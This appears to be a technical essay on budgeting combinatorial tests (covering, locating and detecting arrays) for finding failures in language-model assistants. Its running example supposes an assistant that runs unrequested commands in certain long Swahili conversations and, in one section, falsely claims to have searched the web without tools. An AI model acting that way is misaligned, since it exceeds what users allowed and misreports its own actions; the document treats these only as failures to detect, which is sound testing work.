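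Tracing takes ten calls if the trigger causes a failure every time. If it causes a failure only 20% of the time, each new cell needs 14 calls for a 95% chance of showing a failure when the trigger is still present. In the Swahili example, seven of the ten factors are irrelevant, and there is a 27% chance that at least one of their cells has no failures in 14 calls. The tester would then wrongly count that factor as part of the trigger and report an order of 4 or more. Reducing this risk to 5% takes 23 calls per cell, or 230 in total.

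Learning how orders are distributed therefore takes many calls. As calculated earlier, a tester needs to trace 59 failures, all of order 3 or lower, to conclude that fewer than 5% have an order above 3. That takes 590 calls if the triggers are reliable, but 13,570 at a 20% failure rate, which is more than 22 times the budget. Changing several factors at once would save some calls, but the total would still exceed the budget. With 600 calls, the tester can trace only two or three unreliable failures, so most of the evidence about order has to come from earlier tests or other people's data.

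### Locating and detecting arrays

Some arrays let the tester identify the trigger without follow-up tests. In a locating array, every t-way combination appears in a different set of rows, so the pattern of failing rows identifies the trigger. An array can locate up to d triggers if every set of up to d combinations would make a different set of rows fail. A detecting array meets a stricter condition, which also lets the tester tell when there are more than d triggers.

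*Optimum Mixed Level Detecting Arrays* (Shi, Tang and Yin, 2014) gives an example for the copy function of an email system. The example has one factor with two levels and three factors with three levels, which makes 45 pairs of settings, and the array has 18 tests. Suppose three of the tests fail. The only pair they share is copying the current message from one particular type of client, and that pair appears in no other test.

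An ordinary covering array often leaves several candidate triggers. In the 81-row array that sets six factors by formula, every row with Swahili, twenty turns and code execution also has a one-sentence prompt, so any three of those four settings could be the trigger. Every three-way combination in that array shares its rows with three others. The tester can still infer the order from the number of failing rows, because a reliable trigger of order 1, 2 or 3 makes 27, 9 or 3 rows fail, respectively. Identifying the trigger among the four candidates takes at most three more cells.

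Identifying triggers directly requires more rows. If a combination appeared in only one row, a failure in that row could equally come from any other combination in it. A detecting array for one trigger must therefore include every combination at least twice. For d triggers, it needs at least (d + 1)·vᵗ rows, and d must be smaller than the number of levels. The table compares the sizes for ten three-level factors, using the locating arrays that Dougherty and colleagues built for a single trigger. In the last column, the patterns for any two triggers differ in at least two rows, which gives some protection against a wrong result.

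| Strength | Smallest known covering array | Lower limit for a detecting array | Locating array | Locating array with a margin for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 54 | 132 | 187 |
| 4 | 159 | 162 | 862 | 1,077 |

Smaller locating arrays probably exist at strength 4, because the method Dougherty and colleagues used to find smaller arrays at strength 3 exceeded its one-hour limit at strength 4. Locating several triggers is much harder than locating one. For two three-way triggers in the running example, comparing every pair of possible patterns would take about 14 trillion comparisons. Dougherty and colleagues built arrays for two triggers only at strength 2, with at most ten factors.

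Dougherty and colleagues recommend locating arrays for systems with random behaviour, arguing that testers can't choose tests for such systems from earlier results. That seems wrong for language models, because the tester can rerun a failing cell as often as needed. Random behaviour is a bigger problem for locating arrays. If a trigger appears in three rows and causes a failure 20% of the time, all three rows fail in only 0.8% of runs of the array, so the tester rarely sees the full pattern. Running 14 prompts in each of the 132 rows would take 1,848 calls. Locating arrays are better when failures are reliable and all the tests have to run as one batch.

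### How the estimate goes wrong

Finding no high-order failures in a small pilot is only weak evidence that none exist. The 14-row strength-2 array covers at most 17% of the four-way combinations. A tester who thought there was a 50% chance of a reliable four-way trigger should lower that estimate only to 45–47% after all 14 rows pass.

Like the software failure reports, a pilot's results are biased towards low orders. Suppose a tester runs the same pilot on 30 assistants, each with one trigger. Ten of the triggers are two-way, ten are three-way and ten are four-way. The table shows how many of them cause a visible failure on average.

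| Order of trigger | Assistants | Found by 14 rows, reliable triggers | Found by 81 rows, reliable triggers | Found by 81 rows, 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3–5.2 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.1–1.7 | 9.0 | 1.9 |

With reliable triggers, the 81-row pilot gets the share of failures at each interaction order nearly right. When triggers cause a failure only 20% of the time, 56% of the failures it finds are two-way, although the true share is a third. The tester can correct for this by dividing each count by the chance of finding a trigger of that order, but that requires knowing the failure rate. Unreliable triggers can also make the estimated order too high, because they make the failures that the tester does find look more complex than they are.

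A factor missing from the design can make a predictable failure look random. Suppose the assistant runs unrequested commands in Swahili conversations after twenty turns with code execution, but only when the user's message names a file. If a third of the prompts name a file and the tester hasn't made this a factor, a four-way trigger that always causes the failure looks like a three-way trigger that causes it 33% of the time. This does little harm if the prompts vary, since eight different prompts have a 96% chance of including one that names a file. But if the program that writes the prompts never mentions files, the tests won't reveal the failure at any strength or number of repeats.

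Repeated samples help detect a missing factor. If some prompts in a cell always fail and others never do, their wording must contain something the factors leave out. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures on question templates with changeable values were concentrated on a small subset of those values. Sampling each input more often made this pattern clearer, because chance failures dropped out and consistent ones remained.

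Splitting a factor also makes an old estimate wrong because it raises the interaction order, as it did for language families, even though the model hasn't changed. If the tool factor were split into two on/off factors, for web search and code execution, a failure that needs both tools would go from order 3 to order 4. A strength-3 array would then be guaranteed to cover only half of the four-way combinations of language, conversation and the two tools.

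Reporting the share of cells that fail along with the order therefore helps, because that share stays the same however the factors are divided. Under the four-factor description of Wan and Wang's tests, a single two-way trigger would make at least 16 of the 400 conditions fail, a three-way trigger four or five, and a four-way trigger one. Their average of six or seven failing conditions per affected question suggests that most of these questions had triggers of order 3 or 4, which fits what the strength-2 arrays missed.

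An estimate can also become outdated when the model changes. Jadhav and colleagues ran the same 27 conditions on five OpenAI models. When three prompt changes were combined, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o scored an average of 7.6 and 4.2 points below what the separate effects predicted, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 scored 1.7 and 1.3 points above. The calculation did not work for the reasoning model o3-mini, because the request for JSON by itself raised its score from 59.8% to 88.6% and left little room for further gains. A tester who estimated the order on GPT-4o-mini would expect interactions that mostly disappear in GPT-4.1-mini. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study used one response per problem and has the baseline problem described above.

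### What researchers have measured in language models

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have traced a language model's failures to a set of designed factors and reported how many had each interaction order, or to have used an estimated order to choose an array's strength. The closest studies measure related quantities.

The study that sounds most relevant, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures interactions between words in a prompt rather than between test parameters. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers hide different sets of words and record the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. The interaction between two words is the log-odds with both visible, minus the log-odds with only the first, minus the log-odds with only the second, plus the log-odds with neither. In "He is a green hand",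 for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means separately. The order of an interaction is the number of words in it. Across 50 open-source models, high-order interactions were the most sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

In one of their examples, a trivial change to the prompt template moved the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, but moved the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06. In their case studies, 60–80% of the important interactions changed sign or changed substantially in size, even when the model's answer stayed the same. Fine-tuning, larger models, dense architectures and worked examples in the prompt all reduced this instability, but mainly for low-order interactions.

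A tester can't choose a strength from these results. A single factor setting, such as Swahili, changes nearly every word of the prompt, so an interaction among six words doesn't show whether a failure needs six factor settings. The interactions also come from a fitted model of the log-odds, and a fitted order can differ greatly from a triggering order. The study is more informative about the triggered failure rate. If small changes to a template alter how the model combines the words of a question, prompts in the same cell may well fail at different rates, which is a reason to use several wordings.

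Arif and colleagues found that low-order tests predict average accuracy, but they tested small classifiers, only one of which processes text. Their finding is compatible with the interaction orders of 3 and 4 in Wan and Wang's data, because a failure confined to 1.6% of conditions barely changes an average.

### One strength too low or one too high

How accurate the estimate must be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose the true order in the running example is 3 and the tester uses the 600 calls to run one array in full as many times as possible, without changing its rows. The table shows the chance of seeing the failure.

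| Strength | Passes | Trigger always causes failure | 20% failure rate | 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one too low) | 42 | 33–52% | 33–52% | 29–46% |
| 3 (correct) | 13 | 100% | at least 94% | at least 49% |
| 4 (one too high) | 3 | 100% | at least 87% | at least 37% |

Choosing a strength that is too low is the worse mistake, because repeating the tests never adds the missing combinations. A strength one too high adds 114 calls per pass and, when the trigger is unreliable, lowers the guaranteed chance of seeing the failure by 7 to 12 percentage points. This favours adding one to an uncertain estimate when the budget allows it. The budget doesn't allow it in the design with 20 languages, where strength 4 takes at least 780 calls.

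The advantage of a higher strength disappears when the order is high and the trigger is unreliable. If the true order is 4 and the trigger causes a failure 20% of the time, three passes through the strength-4 array guarantee only a 49% chance of seeing the failure. Thirteen passes through the strength-3 array, whose strength is one too low, give a 31–53% chance.

Reshuffling the levels before each pass removes most of the harm from underestimating the interaction order. With 42 reshuffled passes through the strength-2 array, the chance of seeing a three-way failure is about 99% at a 20% failure rate and about 66% at 5%. The tester gives up the guarantee that every triple appears, but no longer depends on an accurate estimate of the order. A low estimate still matters if the tester can run only one or two passes, or must guarantee that every combination of a certain size was tested.

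### What would settle the question

A decisive study would need results for every combination of the factors that evaluators actually vary, such as language, conversation length and tool access. Six three-level factors have 729 combinations. Running 14 prompts per combination would take 10,206 calls per model. Running 59, enough to detect a 5% failure rate in each combination, would take 43,011. Both totals are far below the 661,500 responses that Wan and Wang recorded for each model.

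The researchers would have to choose the failure rate at which a cell counts as failing, trace every failing cell to its smallest triggers, and report how many triggers have each order. They would need at least 59 traced failures to say anything precise about the rare high orders. They would also have to repeat the measurements on the next version of the same model, because an estimate helps set the strength only if it holds for the model the tester will run next.

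They could then test the procedure on the stored results. They would treat a few hundred responses as the pilot, set the strength from it, and count the distinct triggers that the chosen array finds with the remaining calls. They would compare this count with the counts from a fixed strength of 3 and from random rows, each with the full budget and no pilot. If the pilot-based choice found more triggers on most models, estimating the order would be worth the calls. If it found about the same number, testers could skip the pilot and use the calls for more rows.

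## One budget divided four ways

More rows are one use for the calls that a tester saves by skipping the pilot. The tester could also run more prompts in the rows already chosen. The running example can show which is better, because the 600 calls fit either approach:

- a strength-2 array of 14 rows, with 42 prompts per row (588 calls)
- a strength-3 array of 45 rows, with 13 prompts per row (585 calls)
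- a strength-4 array of 159 rows, with 3 prompts per row (477 calls)
- 600 random rows, with one prompt each

The array sizes are the smallest that Colbourn and colleagues list for ten three-level factors.

### The chance of seeing a failure

For a trigger of order m with a triggered failure rate of q, the chance of seeing at least one failure in B random rows is

1 − (1 − q/vᵐ)ᴮ.

If the trigger appears in r rows of an array and the tester runs n prompts in each, the chance is

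1 − (1 − q)ʳⁿ.

For triggers within the array's strength, r is at least 1 and is larger for simpler triggers. In the strength-4 array, the rows containing any given pair of settings must also cover all pairs of settings of the other eight factors. An exhaustive computer search by Colbourn and colleagues showed that this takes at least 13 rows, so every pair gets at least 39 prompts in the third plan. For triggers above the array's strength, the chance also depends on the share of combinations that the array includes.

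The lower end of each range in the table is the guaranteed chance for triggers within the array's strength, and the lowest possible average for larger triggers. The upper end is the average if the rows spread over the combinations as evenly as possible. The last column gives the highest average any 600 calls could reach.

| Order m | Rate q | 14 rows × 42 | 45 rows × 13 | 159 rows × 3 | 600 random rows | Highest possible |
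|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 33–52% | 100% | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 11–17% | 33–56% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 4–6% | 11–19% | 33–65% | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 33–52% | 94–98% | 87–98% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 11–17% | 31–53% | 49–73% | 77% | 81% |
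| 5 | 0.2 | 4–6% | 10–18% | 16–32% | 39% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 57–71% | 55–73% | 55–66% | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 19–30% | 23–35% | 17–30% | 36% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 6–10% | 8–13% | 6–11% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 2–3% | 3–4% | 2–4% | 5% | 5% |

When the trigger is unreliable, the random rows do at least as well on average as the repeated arrays. When it is reliable, the arrays do better only on triggers of an order no higher than their strength, and by less than 0.1 percentage points. The strength-4 plan is disadvantaged by leaving 123 calls unused. But even 477 random rows would find a four-way trigger 69% of the time at a 20% failure rate, which is near the top of that plan's range.

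With the tester's earlier probabilities for orders 1 to 5 and a 20% failure rate, the overall chance of seeing the failure is 65–71% for the strength-2 plan, 84–88% for strength 3, 85–92% for strength 4 and 93% for random rows.

### Why repeating rows does worse

A four-way trigger appears in about 7.4 of 600 calls on average, whichever rows the tester chooses. At a 20% failure rate, that gives about 1.5 failures.

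The plans differ in how they spread those failures over the possible triggers. The strength-3 array includes between a third and 56% of the four-way combinations. If the trigger is among them, the 13 or more prompts that contain it produce at least 2.6 failures on average, though one would be enough. Otherwise, the array produces none. Repeating rows uses calls to retest the same combinations.

Random rows spread the calls more evenly, but still leave some triples with few. The average triple appears in 22 of the 600 rows, but the least common of the 3,240 triples probably appears in only about eight. If that triple is the trigger, the chance of seeing a 20% failure is 83%. Running the strength-3 array 13 times guarantees a chance of at least 94% for every triple. Repeating the array is better here because the tester cares about the worst case.

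Calbert and Dougherty consider how many times a fixed number of rows can include every combination. With 600 rows and three-level factors, no array can include every triple more than 22 times. Running the 81-row array that sets six factors by formula seven times includes every triple exactly 21 times.

### A fifth plan: one array, then new rows

The tester can keep the array's guarantee without repeating its rows. The fifth plan runs the smallest array of the required strength once and spends the remaining calls on new random rows. If the array has N rows and includes the trigger in r of them, the chance of seeing a failure is

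1 − (1 − q)ʳ · (1 − q/vᵐ)ᴮ⁻ᴺ.

The table compares this plan at strengths 3 and 4 with 600 random rows.

| Order m | Rate q | 600 random rows | 45-row array + 555 random | 159-row array + 441 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 92% | 91–92% | 89–94% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 99% | 99% | 98–99% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 77% | 76–77% | 73–78% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 39% | 38–39% | 35–40% |
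| 2 | 0.02 | 74% | 73–74% | 71–74% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 36% | 35–36% | 32–36% |

Using the array reduces detection very little, because its rows are also new. This also weakens the earlier objection to high strengths, which depended on the tester rerunning the same rows. Choosing between 45 and 159 rows changes the result by only a few points here.

With a budget of 600 rows, the covering array adds little over random rows. On average, 600 random rows miss only about ten of the 17,010 four-way combinations, and they almost certainly include every triple. The tester can see which combinations are missing before making any calls, so the two-stage construction of Sarkar and Colbourn also works here. It would draw about 589 random rows, then add a row for each of the 11 or so missing combinations, so that every four-way combination is included.

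Running the array first is better if the tester may stop early, because the guarantee holds after 45 or 159 calls instead of only at the end. It also does better with smaller budgets. With 60 calls, the 45-row array and 15 random rows always include any three-way trigger, but 60 random rows have only a 90% chance of including a given one.

The tester can also get new rows by reshuffling the levels before each of 13 passes through the 45-row array. This raises the chance of seeing a four-way failure at q = 0.2 from 31–53% to 59–78%, and each triple still appears at least 13 times. Seven reshuffled passes through the 81-row array, followed by 33 random rows, give 80%, one point below the maximum possible. This is the best plan for this design, but it requires at most ten factors with three levels each.

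Repeats are the right choice when the question is about one specific cell. Suppose a developer asks how often the Swahili failure happens in the exact cell where the tester found it. One hundred prompts there would estimate a 20% failure rate to within about 8 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Six hundred random rows have only a 1% chance of including that cell. They include the three-way trigger about 22 times, almost always in different cells, which gives its average failure rate only to within about 17 points.

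### Prompts that cost more than calls

So far, testing a new prompt has taken one call. Suppose instead that each test is a long conversation, and reaching the message being tested takes nine calls. The budget then covers 60 conversations with one final reply each, or fewer conversations with several samples of the final reply.

The next table gives the chance that random rows reveal a three-way trigger with an average failure rate of 20%. As in the earlier discussion of variance, half of the "similar" prompts fail 10% of the time and the other half 30%, while a quarter of the "very different" prompts fail 80% of the time and the rest never fail.

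| Samples per conversation | Conversations | Similar prompts | Very different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 54 | 51% | 38% |
| 6 | 40 | 64% | 31% |

Taking six samples per conversation nearly doubles the chance if the prompts are similar but lowers it if they are very different. Two samples per conversation is a reasonable choice for a tester who doesn't know which case applies.

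The covering array is also more valuable when each prompt takes many calls to build. The 45-row array with four samples per conversation takes 585 calls and includes every three-way trigger, whereas 46 random conversations have only an 82% chance of including any particular trigger. The strength-4 array would take 1,590 calls even with one sample per conversation.

If the main expense is setting up a cell rather than writing a prompt, the tester should write several different prompts for each cell.

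### Many exclusions

As in the earlier plug-in example, exclusions can make some valid combinations too rare for random rows to find. Suppose that four of the ten factors describe how the assistant uses its tools, such as its time limit and the result of its last search. If the assistant has no tools, the only valid level for each of those four is "not applicable". Such factors are known as shielded parameters, and Grömping gives the example of a program's help option that disables all the others.

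After the exclusions, only 243 of the 39,609 valid cells have no tools. Suppose the assistant claims to have searched the web when it has no tools, the language is Swahili and the conversation has twenty turns. If 600 rows are drawn uniformly at random from the valid cells, they have a 34% chance of including this trigger, compared with over 99.9% without the exclusions.

A strength-3 array for this design needs at most 56 rows. If the tester replaces "no tools" in the 45-row array with one of the other two levels, the array covers every valid triple that doesn't involve "no tools". Another 11 rows, all without tools, cover every pair of the five unrestricted factors. The chance of seeing the failure depends on what the tester does after the first 56 calls.

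| Plan | Reliable trigger | 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 random valid rows | 34% | 8% |
| 56-row array + 544 random valid rows | 100% | 26% |
| Ten arrays of 56 rows | 100% | at least 89% |

The fifth plan does badly for unreliable triggers because its random rows rarely include the "no tools" level. Filling the budget with more arrays would work better. Reshuffling levels is no longer safe because it can make valid rows invalid, but a generator that makes some random choices will produce a different valid array each time. Drawing the tool factor first would also help.

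### Background failures

The tables count the tester as successful if any call fails. That makes sense only if the assistant rarely fails without the trigger. Suppose it runs unrequested commands on 5% of prompts, and the Swahili trigger raises this to 25%. The 600 calls would then produce about 30 failures whether or not there is a trigger, so a single failure is very weak evidence of one.

With random rows, the tester would have to look for a triple with unusually many failures. Each triple appears about 22 times, so an ordinary one has about one failure and the trigger has five or six. But some of the 3,240 triples will have several failures by chance. To keep the risk of a false alarm at about 2%, the tester would have to ignore any triple with fewer than eight failures, and the real trigger has eight or more only 16% of the time.

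Repeating rows works better here if the tester holds some calls back. The tester first runs seven prompts in each of the 45 rows, using 315 calls, and selects the rows with at least two failures. About two rows without the trigger will qualify by chance. A row with the trigger qualifies 56% of the time, and many triggers appear in two rows, so the chance of selecting at least one row with the trigger is between 56% and 72%. The remaining 285 calls allow 95 more prompts in each of three rows. A row with the trigger would fail about 24 times and the others about five times each, so the tester can easily tell them apart.

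This plan does much better because all seven prompts in a row share the trigger if the row contains it, so two failures in the same row are informative. The tester still has only a failing cell and needs further calls to trace the trigger.

### A usable risk order

Earlier failures may suggest which levels are likely to trigger new ones. Suppose the tester draws the suspected level of each factor half the time and the other two levels a quarter of the time each. The table shows the chance that 600 random rows reveal a three-way trigger when all three of its levels are suspected ones and when none of them are.

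| How the tester draws the rows | q = 0.02, right | q = 0.02, wrong | q = 0.2, right | q = 0.2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels equally likely | 36% | 36% | 99% | 99% |
| Suspected levels half the time | 78% | 17% | over 99.9% | 85% |
| Half the rows each way | 62% | 27% | over 99.9% | 96% |

At a 20% failure rate, the risk order can gain only about one point and could lose 14, so it isn't worth using. At a 2% failure rate, it is worth using for all the rows if the tester thinks it has at least a 31% chance of being right. Splitting the rows is worthwhile from about a 25% chance, and loses less if the order is wrong. A risk order is therefore most useful for failures that an even draw would probably miss.

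The tester can also put the suspected levels in the entries not needed for coverage, which Grömping calls flexible values, without adding rows. Dougherty notes that the required number of appearances could also vary by combination, though his own method sets the same number for all.

### From pilot to final allocation

The following procedure suits a tester who wants to find failures, can see the results of one batch before choosing the next, and pays about the same for every call. The numbers are for the running example.

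1. **Check what the budget can detect.** A 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 3·vᵐ/q calls. At a 20% failure rate, that is 405 calls for a three-way trigger and 1,215 for a four-way one. If the figure for the order and rate that matter is above the budget, the tester should merge levels, accept a lower chance or ask for more calls before running anything.

2. **Generate the array.** The tester lists the exclusions and generates an array one strength above the estimated order. If it would take more than about half the budget, the tester uses the estimated order instead. With an estimate of 2, this gives the 45-row array. With 20 languages, the strength-3 array can take 283 rows, which is just within the limit.

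3. **Run the array once, with a new prompt in each row.** This is the pilot, and it counts towards the final result. It also shows whether any rows are invalid, whether the prompts contain their assigned levels, and what each test really costs. If prompts are expensive, the tester should sample some of them twice to find out how much the replies vary.

4. **Run ten more prompts in each failing cell.** A cell with a reliable trigger will keep failing. A cell that failed because of a 5% background rate will pass all ten 60% of the time. If most of the failures turn out to be background, the tester should switch to the plan with seven prompts per row.

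5. **Spend up to three-quarters of the budget on new rows.** Without exclusions, nine more reshuffled passes bring the total to 450 calls, apart from any reruns. Every triple then has at least ten prompts, enough for an 89% chance of seeing a 20% failure. With exclusions, the tester generates a new array for each pass. If the failures that matter are rare and there is a plausible risk order, half the new rows can favour the suspected levels.

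6. **Trace each failure as it appears.** The remaining 150 calls are for this. They cover many reliable triggers at ten calls each, but not one complete trace at a 20% failure rate, which takes about 230. In that case, the tester can test only the factors that seem most likely to matter. Once the trigger is known, later rows should leave it out so that it doesn't hide other failures.

7. **Release the reserve if nothing has failed.** The last 150 calls pay for three more passes, and every triple then has at least 13 prompts. If all of them pass, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence for any given triple, a failure rate above about 21%.

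If all calls must run in one batch, the tester can't use steps 4, 6 and 7 and should run 13 reshuffled passes from the start. Giving up the reserve raises the chance of seeing a four-way failure at a 20% rate from 50–69% to 59–78%, but leaves no calls to find its cause.
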